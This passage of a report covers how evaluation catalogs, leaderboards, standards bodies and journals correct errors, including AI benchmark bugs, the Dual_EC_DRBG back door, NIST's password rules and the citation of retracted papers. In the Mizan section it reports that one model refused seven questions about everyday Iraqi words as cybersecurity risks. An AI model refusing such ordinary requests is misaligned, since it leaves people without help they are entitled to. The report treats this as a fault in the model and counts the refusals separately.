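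Users can't easily add such a warning themselves. The AI Fairness 360 page has a link for modifying the entry and a form for describing a use case, but no visible way to report a fault. In December 2025, neither that entry nor the OECD's *Aequitas* entry had any use cases.

### Has the vetting changed?

The OECD's statements about vetting conflict. In July 2026, its description of the catalog said the Secretariat "vets submissions to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but a disclaimer at the bottom of the same page said the tools and metrics "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD". Perhaps staff check the descriptions but not the tools. If so, they should have questioned the description of LIME. It's unclear whether the Secretariat began these checks after Perset's reply.

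The other rules don't target errors. The OECD reviews the catalog regularly and says it removes any initiative that goes two years without an update. This would remove abandoned tools, but it might also remove sound tools that need no updates. A flawed tool can stay as long as somebody keeps updating it. Kaye and Dixon date the Aequitas entry, and one of two entries for AI Fairness 360, to February 2022. Since both tools were still listed in December 2025, either someone had updated them or the OECD wasn't applying the rule strictly.

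The OECD also imports software from GitHub automatically. It takes projects in roughly the top 10% for stars and forks (the top 1%, according to another part of the page) and uses ChatGPT to fill in some of the classification before a review. Popularity is a poor filter for flawed methods because SHAP and LIME are among the most popular of their type. It can also create misplaced trust. In the survey of data scientists, some trusted SHAP-based tools because they were popular, without understanding the output.

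Better vetting would take a lot of work because the catalog is broad and still growing. In summer 2026 the OECD added evaluation software, governance frameworks, and a program that detects unusual water use in Amazon's buildings. Checking all of these would require experts in several fields. Adding a warning to the 15 entries that a published review has already identified would take far less work.

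### How Inspect Evals handles a fault

At Inspect Evals, which Arcadia Impact helped found and Generality Labs now maintains, a user who finds a fault files a public bug report and uploads the log of a run that shows it. The maintainers review the log to work out how serious the fault is and what caused it. A log is much better evidence than a complaint about a low score.

However, most users can't submit the repair, because the maintainers now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. Allaire had introduced the catalog as a repository of community contributions. The maintainers give no reason for the restriction in their notice. One plausible reason is that someone has to review every outside contribution, and AI has made code much easier to write than to check. A careless change could also put a new error into a test that safety institutes use. But a user who has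 already written a one-line fix has to wait for an approved contributor to make it.

CORE-Bench's rounding bug gives a rough idea of how long a fix can take. The catalog's version could still reject rounded answers for almost three weeks after the benchmark's creators started accepting them. It's unclear whether the catalog's maintainers received a bug report or read about the bug in the leaderboard team's post.

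After a release, the fix reaches only users who upgrade. Researchers often stick to one version of a package so that others can reproduce their results, which also preserves its bugs. The Python Package Index, which distributes most Python software, lets maintainers "yank" a bad release. Installation programs then skip that release unless someone asks for exactly that version. But Inspect Evals is a single package containing many evaluations, so yanking a release over a scoring bug in one evaluation would affect all the other evaluations.

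Two people running the same release of the catalog can also get different scores if they use different versions of the underlying Inspect framework. Version 0.30.0 of the catalog, released on November 23, 2026, works with any version of Inspect from 0.3.285 onwards.

### Evaluations hosted elsewhere

Generality Labs also runs a register where people can list an evaluation by linking to their own code and documentation. This could speed up some corrections. If the catalog had linked to the original CORE-Bench code instead of keeping its own version, its maintainers wouldn't have needed to fix the rounding bug separately.

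Catalog maintainers can't repair code that belongs to someone else. If an author ignores a bug report, they can warn users or remove the link, as the OECD can. An author might also change the code after it is listed, so that two people who follow the same link a month apart run different tests. How well a catalog avoids these problems depends largely on what the maintainers check before they accept a listing, and on whether the link points to a specific version of the code.

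UK AI Security Institute's *Evals*, an index of evaluations that run on Inspect, shows how confusing multiple hosts can be. Some of its entries come from Inspect Evals and others from Inspect Harbor, a package for running tasks written for a different framework. Several benchmarks appear twice, with differences:

| Benchmark | One entry | The other entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier-CS | 238 problems | 172 problems, without the research track |
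| SWE-Lancer | 460 tasks | 463 tasks |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 tasks, with GitHub and the project history blocked | 731 tasks, with no mention of blocking |

The two SWE-bench Pro entries are the most worrying pair. Scale AI found that copying solutions from GitHub could add almost 16 percentage points to a model's score, so the choice of entry could affect the score more than the choice of model. Neither description mentions that OpenAI had retracted its recommendation of the benchmark or that Scale AI had released a repaired version. One of the two SWE-bench Verified entries still states that human engineers confirmed that every problem was solvable, which OpenAI's later audit contradicts.

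The index also includes a useful check. RExBench tests whether AI agents can extend existing research, and one of its original creators adapted two of its tasks for Harbor. To see whether the two versions matched, he ran the same model three times on each. The model scored 100% on both versions of one task. On the other task, it scored 100% on the new version and 66.67% on the original, probably because one of the three runs failed. This is too little data to show that the versions are equivalent, but the same comparison with more runs would catch many errors introduced in adapting a benchmark.

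### Retracted runs on Mizan

Leaderboards are catalogs of scores, and Mizan, Iraq's national benchmark for language models, has unusually clear rules for correcting its scores. In *Mizan*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) tested 27 systems on two tracks, standard Arabic and the Iraqi dialect. After publication, the leaderboard's charts revealed two runs that had scored near zero on one track. One of the models had done worse than random guessing on one track but normally on the other, which pointed to a technical failure rather than a lack of ability. The team publicly retracted both runs and retested the models.

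The team then improved its testing software and reran the whole leaderboard. The new runs superseded the old ones, which remain on record. Overall scores moved by an average of 0.5 points, and by about 1.2 at most, so the earlier results had been sound apart from the two retracted runs. (This comparison wouldn't reveal a wrong answer key, because both rounds used the same questions.)

Each run also gets a certificate with a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the result. Anyone can look up a certificate on a public page, which still lists revoked certificates and marks them as revoked. A matching fingerprint confirms that the score is unaltered, but the score could still be wrong.

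Mizan's other safeguard is that a person must approve each result before publication, but someone apparently approved the two spoiled runs. The failures were noticeable in the charts only because they were so extreme. If an outage had ruined 5% of a model's answers, the model's score would have looked ordinary.

The team also had to avoid retracting a low score that was correct. Claude Fable 5 refused seven questions about everyday Iraqi words, such as *khosh* ("good"), as cybersecurity risks. The refusals came back as empty answers, which looked like another technical failure, but the same seven questions came back empty in three separate runs, and Anthropic's own interface showed that the model was refusing them. The team counted them as failures and reported the refusals separately. This is good practice, because discarding every run with empty answers would have hidden a real fault in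 the model.

### Corrections that software can read

Users have to look up corrections on Mizan or in Inspect Evals to learn of them. MITRE ATT&CK, a catalog of hacking techniques, makes checking for corrections easier to automate. MITRE, a US nonprofit, publishes it as structured data that security software can import. When MITRE replaces an entry, it sets a field called `revoked` and adds a `revoked-by` link to the new entry. When it drops an entry without a direct replacement, it sets a field called `x_mitre_deprecated`. The old entry stays in the data, so security teams' existing references to it still work. For example, when MITRE reorganised the catalog in 2020, it revoked its entry for attacks that use PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, and linked it to a new entry under a broader heading.

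The OECD could add a similar field to the entries for SHAP and LIME, with a date and a link to the criticism. However, catalogs use the status terms differently. MITRE's "revoked" is closer to "superseded", since a revoked entry wasn't necessarily wrong, whereas a revoked certificate on Mizan means that the run was bad. The fields also help only if the importing software checks them. ATT&CK is good evidence that a publisher can attach a status to every entry, but weak evidence that users act on it.

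Scores are harder to correct than catalog entries because people copy them into papers, dashboards and press releases. Shared formats could help by keeping details of the test attached to the score. Mizan's results files record the exact state of the testing software, the model's provider and the settings. In early 2026, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, launched a more general format called Every Eval Ever, meant to hold results from many evaluation programs. A dashboard could use details like these to find every CORE-Bench score from before version 2.0.0 of the catalog's code and mark it as outdated.

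The dashboard's owner still has to find out that something is wrong. A results file contains only what the evaluator knew when they created it, so a copy made before anyone discovered a bug will never include a warning. A correction can reach the dashboard only if the file has a permanent identifier and the dashboard keeps checking that identifier against an up-to-date list of corrections. Scientific publishing already has retraction data that software can check this way. Mizan's certificates and lookup page could serve the same purpose, but they cover only Mizan's own results.

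## How do standards bodies correct a published standard?

A catalog's maintainers can edit an entry whenever they like, but standards bodies have formal rules for changing a standard because people write contracts, laws and software around its exact wording. ISO and IEC reissue the document with the errors fixed. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, never changes a published text but lists its errors in a public database. NIST issues new versions and keeps the old ones online with a warning on the front. These methods work fairly well for misprints, but they have been much slower to correct text that said what its authors intended but was wrong.

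### ISO and IEC

Under the 2026 rules of ISO/IEC, a correction has to fix an error or ambiguity that got into the text by accident and could lead people to apply it incorrectly or unsafely. Information that has gone out of date since publication doesn't qualify. The procedure has four steps:

1. Someone reports the suspected error to the secretariat of the committee responsible for the document. The rules don't limit who may do this.
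2. The committee's manager and chair confirm the error, if necessary with help from the project leader and the national members.
3. The secretariat sends a proposal to the chief executive's office, which decides whether to issue a correction.
4. If it agrees, the office publishes a corrigendum that lists the changes, along with a corrected version of the whole document.

The chief executive's office has to consider both the financial implications for the organization and the interests of users. This test is slightly awkward because leaving an error in place mostly harms users.

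None of the four steps has a deadline. One correction to the information-security standard 27001 took about a year. The 2013 edition called for an inventory of "assets associated with information", which, read literally, leaves out the information itself. ISO/IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2014) added the word "information" in September 2014.

Test laboratories and certification bodies can get a faster answer by asking for a clarification. Once a working group accepts the request, it has four weeks to reply, and ISO or IEC posts the reply online. A clarification can explain an ambiguous formula, but it can't correct a wrong one because it can't change any requirement.

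For any other technical change, the committee has to amend the document (change part of it) or revise it (reopen all of it). In both cases, the committee opens a new project, drafts the text and puts it to a vote. A document can have two amendments; if it needs a third, the committee must publish a new edition instead. Withdrawing a document takes a formal decision by the committee, and if members vote by correspondence, the ballot must stay open for at least six weeks.

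Under ISO's current rules, each document has a "stability date", the end of the period in which users can expect it to stay the same. For the first edition of an International Standard, this can be at most five years away, though people often describe five years as the interval for every review. The committee then confirms, changes or withdraws the document. A confirmation can last up to 12 years, and there is no limit on the number of confirmations. The committee may act before these periods end if it sees a reason to.

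Someone who owns an old copy may not hear about a correction. The corrected version lists the changes in its foreword, and the secretariat informs the committee's members, but copies already downloaded don't change. ANSI, the US member of ISO, emails customers of its online shop when a document is revised or amended, but only if they have added it to an alert list. On its page for ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), a standard for managing AI, the Swiss standards shop warns customers that they have to buy amendments and new versions separately.

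### The IETF's public list of errors

The IETF publishes its standards as numbered documents called RFCs. Anyone can report an error in one by filling in a web form with the original text, a proposed correction and an explanation, and marking the error as technical or editorial. The report goes online at once with the status "Reported", and for a typical IETF standard the system emails the document's authors, the working group that wrote it and the directors of the relevant subject area (Russo and Mahoney, 2025, *Current Process for Handling RFC Errata Reports*).

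The area directors make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which has the final say on technical errors in IETF documents. Directors can hand the review to someone else, and the RFC series' own staff deal with clear editorial errors. Under guidelines from the IESG (2021), each report ends up in one of three categories:

- Verified: the error is real, and people who use the RFC should know about it.
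- Rejected: the report is wrong, or it proposes a change big enough to need a new RFC.
- Hold for Document Update: the point may be worth considering in the next version, but the current one doesn't need it.

A report counts as an erratum only if the text was already wrong when it was published. New information and changes of opinion don't qualify. By this rule, the rounding bug in CORE-Bench would be an erratum, but the contamination of SWE-bench Verified would not, because most of it happened after publication. ISO uses nearly the same rule.

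The three categories don't cover every case. One reply in the mailing-list thread *Updated IESG Statement "IESG Processing of RFC Errata for the IETF Stream"* points out that a report can identify a real problem but propose a bad fix, which might make things worse. Reviewers can edit a report before they verify it, but this helps only if they know the right fix.

There is unusually good data on how the system performs. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2023), in *Errare humanum est*, analysed all 6,759 reports from 2001 to 2022:

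| Status | Share of reports |
| --- | --- |
| Verified | 42.5% |
| Held for the next version | 30.3% |
| Still awaiting a decision | 14.2% |
| Rejected | 13% |

The median report of a technical error arrived 1,138 days after publication, or a little over three years, and only 7.3% of all reports came within the first 30 days. The study doesn't give a typical time from report to decision, but some reports had been waiting for more than a decade. When the IESG published its guidelines in 2021, Brian Carpenter asked on the mailing list whether it planned to deal with the backlog, citing an RFC with three unprocessed reports, the oldest about four years old.

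Holding an error for the next version works only if one is published. Of the 930 RFCs with at least one held report, only 40% had since been updated or replaced. This is less serious than it sounds, because many of the held errors were trivial and some of the other RFCs were probably too recent to need a new version.

More recent figures look much better. In the thread *Datatracker login for errata*, Jean Mahoney, who works on the RFC series, reported that 80% of the 179 reports processed in 2022 were verified and only 7% held. The 2021 guidelines had moved typos and grammatical errors from "held" to "verified", which could account for much of the change. Anyone who uses a verification rate to judge the quality of error reports therefore has to check what the categories meant that year.

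### Who sees an IETF correction?

The IETF displays verified errata next to the text they correct in a web version of each RFC. The RFC Editor's *Errata in RFCs* explains that the plain-text, PDF and XML versions don't include them. When reviewers decide on a reported technical error, the system emails the person who reported it, the RFC's authors and the relevant IETF groups, but it has no list of the programmers who have built software from the RFC.

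In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) tried to measure how far uncorrected text spreads. He searched for the faulty passages from 2,321 verified errata in 147.6 million web pages, a sample of a dataset used to train language models. For 60 of the errata (2.6%), at least one page still had the wrong text more than a month after someone reported the error. One of these passages has "larger" instead of "smaller" in an RFC's rule about how much data a connection may send when it starts. He found the corrected wording for only two of the 60.

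These numbers are rough because an AI model judged whether each page reproduced the error, and because they depend heavily on which date counts as the correction date. When Gracia used the date each erratum was last updated, only two of the 60 remained. That is probably too strict, because a database migration in 2019 reset many of those dates. The sample also covered less than 1% of the English part of the dataset, so there are likely more copies elsewhere.

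A second experiment by Gracia, on corrections to EU law, suggests that labels matter a lot. He showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, which is about chance. When each passage came with its date and the words "original text" or "corrigendum", the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. The labeled test was easy because the labels nearly state the answer, but a passage copied from an RFC usually has no label.

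The IETF may change its errata process. Russo and Mahoney described the system to support a discussion about redesigning how errata are reported, reviewed and publicised, and the March 2026 version of their description still shows the same system.

### NIST's updates, revisions and withdrawals

NIST sorts corrections by how much they change. Under a procedure from NIST (2020), the agency's library can replace a file in the first 10 days after publication to fix spelling, grammar or formatting. After that, even a small correction needs an "errata update", a new copy with its own permanent link. An errata update can clear up an ambiguity, but changing the technical substance requires a new revision, which for the cryptography documents below means at least one round of public comment.

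NIST's errata updates can therefore fix less than an ISO corrigendum can. ISO could correct a wrong formula without a vote, but NIST would seem to need a full revision. About two and a half years after publishing its May 2022 guidance on supply-chain security, NIST issued a typical errata update, which clarified some of the advice and fixed mistakes such as wrongly numbered security controls. NIST announced the update by email.

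NIST also runs scheduled reviews of its cryptography standards, aiming to cover each one at least every five years. According to NIST's *Background and Approach*, a review board first asks the public for comments, then publishes a proposed decision and asks for comments again. NIST's management makes the final decision to keep, update, revise or withdraw the document, or to move its content elsewhere.

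NIST's *Completed Reviews* gives dates for 22 publications reviewed since 2021. The time from the first call for comments to the final decision ranged from 4 to 31 months, with a median of about 13. NIST decided to revise half of the publications, which meant it still had to write new versions. In March 2023, for example, it decided to revise its standard for hash functions, which are used to detect changes to data. One aim was to remove SHA-1, a function that researchers had publicly broken in 2017. NIST said in *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard* that it had not yet begun the revision.

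NIST's *Publication Decision Options* allows immediate withdrawal of a document, without the usual review, if someone finds technical errors in it that harm the people who rely on it.

NIST normally keeps a withdrawn publication at its original link, behind a cover page that gives the reason for the withdrawal and names any replacement. Someone who follows an old citation therefore sees the warning before the text. As with ISO and the IETF, this doesn't help anyone reading a saved copy.

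### Dual_EC_DRBG

Deciding that a standard needs correcting can be the slowest part of the correction. Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker can't guess. In June 2006, NIST published a standard with four methods for generating them. One of these, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which also supplied two of its constants, the points $P$ and $Q$ on an elliptic curve.

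The generator keeps a secret number $s_i$, its state. At each step it computes an output and a new state:

$$r_i = x(s_i Q), \qquad s_{i+1} = x(s_i P),$$

where $x$ takes the first coordinate of a point. It publishes $r_i$ with the first 16 bits removed. Normally, nobody can work back from the output to the state.

Now suppose that whoever chose the points picked them so that $P = eQ$, and kept the number $e$. This person sees an output and tries all $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possibilities for the missing bits, one of which gives the point $s_i Q$. Multiplying that point by $e$ gives

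$$e(s_i Q) = s_i(eQ) = s_i P,$$

and the first coordinate of $s_i P$ is the generator's next state. Checking the candidates against the next output shows which one is right. From then on, the person can predict every number the generator produces, and read whatever it was supposed to protect.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| January 2005 | Two researchers at the company Certicom apply for a patent that describes the back door and ways to avoid it |
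| June 2006 | NIST publishes the standard, with the NSA's points |
| August 2007 | Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explain the possible back door at a cryptography conference |
| January 2012 | NIST reissues the standard and keeps the generator |
| September 2013 | Newspapers report, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. Within a week, NIST advises against using the generator |
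| April 2014 | NIST drops the generator from a draft revision |
| June 2015 | NIST publishes the final revision without it |

NIST took six years after the 2007 conference talk to issue a warning, and another 21 months to remove the generator. The talk had shown that a back door was possible, and Shumow and Ferguson were careful not to accuse anyone of inserting one. Only someone who knew $e$ could prove that a back door existed, so outsiders could hardly have supplied proof. A standards body that waits for proof in a case like this may never get it. NIST could have replaced the points with ones generated in public, or dropped the method, since the other three were much faster.

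The lack of urgency was partly because few experts expected anyone to use such a slow generator. But the security company RSA had made it the default in a widely used toolkit. Reuters reported in December 2013 that RSA had done so under a $10 million contract with the NSA. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products.

Some products also kept using Dual_EC_DRBG after NIST advised against it. In December 2015, more than two years after that advice, the network company Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Juniper had been using the generator with its own $Q$, and outside researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced that $Q$ with a different one.

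NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. The committee brought in seven experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In July 2014, it reported that NIST had relied too much on the NSA's expertise. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, work more openly, and be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

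In 2016 NIST published a new description of how it develops cryptographic standards, with commitments to openness and regular review. The scheduled reviews described above are part of that system, and NIST posts the public comments it receives on them. Its AI centre chose not to post the comments on its draft guidance on benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. It's hard to say whether the new system would catch a similar problem sooner. NIST has already missed the five-year target for this standard. It announced plans for the next revision and asked for comments in September 2025, ten years after removing the generator.

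### The password rules

Nobody suspected bad faith behind NIST's password advice. In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at NIST, wrote an appendix on password strength for a guide that NIST published in June 2004. The appendix became the best-known source for two rules that office workers came to hate, that passwords should mix different kinds of characters and that they should be changed regularly.

Burr had almost no data on the passwords people really choose, so the appendix used a rule of thumb. It measured strength in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits and each of the next seven for 2. A rule requiring capitals and non-letters added 6. An eight-character password under that rule therefore had

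$$4 + (7 \times 2) + 6 = 24 \text{ bits},$$

or about 17 million equally likely possibilities.

Data became available when hackers broke into websites and leaked the passwords. The largest leak, in December 2009, contained 32 million passwords from RockYou. In 2010 Matt Weir and three colleagues ran cracking programs on passwords from RockYou and other leaks, and found that NIST's estimates poorly predicted how well passwords resisted attack. People follow the rules in predictable ways, such as putting the capital at the beginning and a "1" at the end, so the rules add much less than 6 bits against an attacker who knows these habits.

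The same year, Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested the rule requiring regular password changes, using old passwords from more than 7,700 accounts at the University of North Carolina. They wrote a program that guessed a person's next password from the previous one. For 17% of the accounts, it needed five guesses on average. With unlimited guesses, it found 41% of the new passwords within seconds. Many people had evidently just changed a digit. Regular changes still lock out an attacker who can't guess the new password, but they also push people towards simpler passwords, and the benefit looked small.

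NIST reversed its advice in June 2017, 13 years after the original guide and seven after these studies. It told organizations to stop requiring particular kinds of character, to ask for a new password only when there was evidence that someone had compromised the old one, and to reject common and leaked passwords. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* that summer that he regretted much of what he had written. In 2025 NIST made the advice stricter, changing "should not" to "shall not" for both character requirements and routine password changes.

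Under ISO's or the IETF's rules, the guide would have needed a revision rather than an error notice. It contained no misprint, and the finding that people choose predictable passwords would count as new information.

Organizations were slow to follow. Microsoft removed regular password changes from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. The 2022 version of the payment card industry's security standard still required changes every 90 days for accounts protected only by a password, unless companies monitored the accounts for signs of risk. Also in 2022, Kevin Lee, Sten Sjöberg and Arvind Narayanan found that 45% of 120 popular websites still required passwords to include particular kinds of characters. The people running some of those sites may never have read either version of NIST's advice. An old rule can survive in software, audit checklists and other organizations' standards long after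 its author has dropped it, and the people who enforce it may not know where it came from.

### The record of AI standards so far

ISO and IEC's main AI standards have had few changes, and those under way mostly concern new subjects. There is no sign of a published corrigendum, amendment or new edition for any of these four documents:

- ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. Europe has adopted the 2023 text as its own standard, which Slovenia published in May 2026 as SIST's *Information technology* (2026).
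- ISO/IEC's *Guidance on risk management* (2023), number 23894, covers risk management for AI.
- ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), number 24027, describes ways to measure bias. Singapore Standards' *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) adopts the 2021 text unchanged.
- ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), number 24029-1, is an overview of methods for testing whether a neural network still works when its inputs change.

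Two more basic documents from 2022 are being amended. ISO/IEC 22989 defines AI terms. A draft amendment, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds definitions related to generative AI, and the committee registered a second amendment in October 2025. ISO/IEC 23053 is a framework for describing machine-learning systems. Its first amendment went to a committee ballot in October 2024, and ISO's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Using Machine Learning (ML)* shows that work on a second began a year later. If either document needs a third amendment, the committee will have to publish a new edition.

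The terminology standard was published in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release. DIN, the German standards body, began its project for the generative AI amendment in May 2024, according to its *Information technology* (2025), and the text was still a draft in 2025. The international AI vocabulary therefore had no agreed definition of generative AI for at least two years after ChatGPT's release.

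The absence of corrigenda is weak evidence that the four unchanged documents are free of errors. About a third of the IETF's standards-track RFCs have at least one error report, but RFCs are free and programmers have to follow them line by line. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs cited more often by other IETF documents also tend to have more reported errors (a correlation of 0.33), which suggests that people find more errors when a document gets more attention. One shop charges €153 for the 31-page overview of robustness testing, which probably limits the number of critical readers. ISO also has a high threshold for issuing a correction. Much of this guidance is also general, and a requirement to assess risks regularly can't easily be wrong in the way a scoring formula can.

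### Is five years too long for AI?

If the current limits apply to the report on bias, its stability date is the end of 2026. The management standard's stability date would be the end of 2028, and the committee could then confirm the standard until 2040.

A standard that named particular AI benchmarks or task lengths would be out of date long before its first scheduled review. OpenAI introduced SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026, and it recommended the replacement for less than five months. METR estimates that time horizons double every 207 days. At that rate, they would grow roughly 450-fold in five years.

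Standards bodies would also struggle to produce such a standard in time. ISO's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* covers the use of statistical methods to test robustness. The German project for it, DIN's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, began in August 2023, and the document was still a draft in 2026.

For this subject, three years may be acceptable. The right way to calculate a confidence interval doesn't change when a new model comes out, and many of the errors in earlier sections, such as CORE-Bench's collapsing prediction intervals, violated statistical principles that are decades old. A standard that is revised slowly can reasonably cover sample sizes, uncertainty, record-keeping and the reporting of failures. It is poorly suited to lists of recommended benchmarks, pass marks, or claims about what current models can't do.

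### The case for slow revision

The best argument for correcting standards slowly is that people need to know what they must comply with. ISO and IEC say they set a stability date so that users can rely on a document "without unforeseen changes". A company that has spent a year preparing for an audit under one version can't easily switch to another halfway through. Frequent changes also make results harder to compare, as with the several versions of SWE-bench Pro.

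Quick corrections can cause new problems. The IETF tells its area directors to set a fairly high bar for approving errata because past approvals have had unintended consequences for systems already in use and have confused programmers for long periods. The problem was worst with changes to the numeric codes that programs use to identify each other's messages. If some software follows the original text and some follows the correction, the programs may no longer work together. Correcting an AI benchmark carries less of this risk, since laboratories that use different versions get scores that can't be compared, but their systems still work.

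The median RFC published in 2020 took 1,170 days from first draft to publication, and defenders of the process say that a large and varied community needs that long to reach consensus. This is a good argument about legitimacy, but the evidence that broad review also prevents errors is weak. McQuistin and colleagues found no significant link between the number of IETF subject areas involved in discussing a draft and the number of errors people later reported in it. Specialist reviews and automated checks of the formal parts of a text did reduce the number of reports, and both can be done quickly.

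Slow procedures may also protect a standard from capture, or control by a group it is supposed to constrain. An AI company whose model does badly on a test would like to change the test, but one company would struggle to win a two-thirds vote of national members. Governments can apply pressure too, as the White House did in 2025 when it told NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework. But a rule that makes changes difficult protects whatever is already in the text. In the case of Dual_EC_DRBG, the agency with an interest in the outcome got its method in at the start, and the slow process kept it there. At ISO, negative votes from just over a quarter of the members voting can block an amendment that fixes a problem.

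Most of these arguments concern changing a requirement and don't justify delaying a warning. NIST took only a few days to advise against Dual_EC_DRBG in September 2013, although formally removing it took until 2015. It could have given the same advice in 2007 without changing the standard. The password guide could also have carried a note from 2010 onwards saying that new evidence had cast doubt on it. The IETF does something similar by posting every error report at once and marking it as unverified until someone has checked it. The drawback is that some of the posted reports are wrong, and about one in eight is rejected.

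ISO and IEC have two faster procedures for material that needs frequent changes. A committee can propose a maintenance agency, a small group with authority to update one document, or it can publish a standard as a database and maintain the entries under separate rules. Either would suit a list of AI benchmarks and their current statuses. The general rules for running and reporting a test could stay in an ordinary standard.

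## Do retraction notices stop people from relying on flawed work?

Scientific journals also have to deal with published errors, and researchers have studied the results more closely than they have for standards. When an article is too flawed to correct, the journal retracts it and usually leaves the original online with a label. The evidence suggests that retraction reduces later use somewhat at best. Most authors who cite a retracted paper don't mention the retraction, and warning emails made no measurable difference to citations in a large randomised trial.

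### How a retraction works

Many journals follow the *Retraction guidelines* of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which published the third version in September 2025. Authors, readers, universities and publishers can raise a concern. Under these guidelines, the editor makes the final decision on whether to retract unless they are compromised or have a conflict of interest. The publisher can help investigate and make recommendations, but COPE wants to limit the influence of the publisher's business interests.

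Editors decide whether an article is reliable and leave the question of blame to the authors' institution. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026) quotes the rule that editors who suspect misconduct should tell the institution early, but shouldn't wait for its investigation if they are already confident that the article is unreliable.

Editors have three main options, which Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* summarises:

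- a correction, for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions
- a retraction, when there is clear evidence that the findings are unreliable or that the authors committed misconduct
- an expression of concern, which warns readers about a credible problem that the editor can't yet confirm

The grounds for retraction also cover articles that depend on other people's errors. If the conclusions of a systematic review (a study that collects all the research on a question) rely on retracted work, the journal may retract the review too. Benchmark maintainers have no equivalent rule for benchmarks that reuse faulty questions.

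The retraction notice must link to the article and give its title and authors, as Concytec, Peru's science agency, explains in its summary of the new version. Editors should also mention any relevant outside investigation. They can name the person who reported the problem if that person agrees, according to the news site Retraction Watch.

COPE sets no deadline for publishing a retraction notice. Andrew Grey, a New Zealand researcher who has exposed many unreliable papers, told Retraction Watch that a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision but can currently take many months. COPE's chair replied that cases vary too much for a fixed limit. If a credible concern will take several months to resolve, COPE recommends publishing an expression of concern in the meantime. This is still slower than the IETF, which posts every error report at once.

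Retractions take a long time. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, looked at 1,330 retracted medical trials. The median time from publication to retraction was 21 months, and a quarter of the retractions took more than seven years. By then other researchers may have built a lot on the results.

### Making the status readable by software

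Many readers never visit the journal's page for an article. They find it in a database, open a saved PDF or copy the reference from another paper. The US National Information Standards Organization, which writes standards for publishers and libraries, tried to address this with NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024). Its recommendations to publishers include:

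- Put "RETRACTED:" at the start of the title. The colon lets software distinguish a retracted article from one about, say, retracted teeth.
- Watermark the PDF and add the date of the retraction.
- Publish a separate notice that anyone can read for free, and link the notice and the article in both directions.
- Send the new status in a standard format to the databases and archives that received the original.

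Databases should then display the label and include it in any reference that users download. NISO lists 23 data fields for a retracted article and 20 for the notice, and considers eight in each group essential, but the reason for the retraction isn't one of them. Publishers usually write the reason as free text, and the working group postponed creating a shared list of reasons.

NISO also warns that readers and software may wrongly infer from a missing tag that nobody found misconduct. A publisher may need a university's consent before it can mention such a finding. Likewise, the lack of a warning in an evaluation catalog, as in the OECD's entry for LIME, isn't evidence that a method is sound.

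The recommendations are voluntary, and they ask publishers to inform researchers whose studies rely heavily on the retracted article only "where appropriate and feasible". It's too early to say whether the recommendations have worked. Labeling did need to improve. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* checked 120 retracted papers and found that only 98 had a clear label on at least one public version.

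### Citations after retraction

*Continued use of retracted papers* (Hsiao and Schneider, 2021) examined 7,813 retracted papers in the medical database PubMed. It found 13,252 passages that cited these papers after their retraction, and only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. *NISO's Communication of Retractions, Removals and Expressions of Concern (CREC) Recommended Practice* (Bakker, 2025) also gives a general figure of about 5%. Citing a paper doesn't always mean relying on its result, but the other 95% of passages didn't tell readers that the paper had been retracted.

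The effect of retraction on citations is harder to determine, because most papers eventually get fewer citations anyway. Hsiao and Schneider describe an earlier study in which citations fell after retraction for 240 of 250 papers, but ageing could explain part of the drop.

A better method is to compare citations with the trend before the retraction. An analysis of 218 retracted trials that did this found that citations fell 23% below the expected level in the first month and by another 1.9% in each of the next 24 months. At those rates, citations would be at about half the expected level after two years. Similar trials that had not been retracted showed no significant drop. The estimate of the initial fall is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 38%.

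A 2026 preprint found that retractions and other notices had almost no effect on citations. Hugo Studd and three colleagues followed 172 papers by one nutrition researcher, whose trials they had reported to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers, attached some other notice to 79 and done nothing about 70. According to Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* (2026), citations rose, peaked 45 to 65 months after publication and then declined in much the same way whether or not a paper had a notice.

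The timing of the notices may explain much of the difference between these results. Those on the nutrition papers appeared an average of five years after publication, around when citations would have started to fall anyway. With only 23 retractions, the preprint could also easily miss a moderate effect. Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the 2021 study, doubts that results for one researcher's papers apply generally. The larger analysis is probably the better guide, but even in that analysis about half the expected citations continued.

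Some of these authors may never have seen a warning. A reader of the Retraction Watch article reported downloading the references for 47 retracted papers in one batch from the database Web of Science. Their retracted status appeared only in the article-type field, and the reader's reference software raised no alert. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how a publisher's correct label can fail to reach the reader.

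### Do direct warnings work?

Two randomised trials have tested whether it helps to email the people who cited retracted work.

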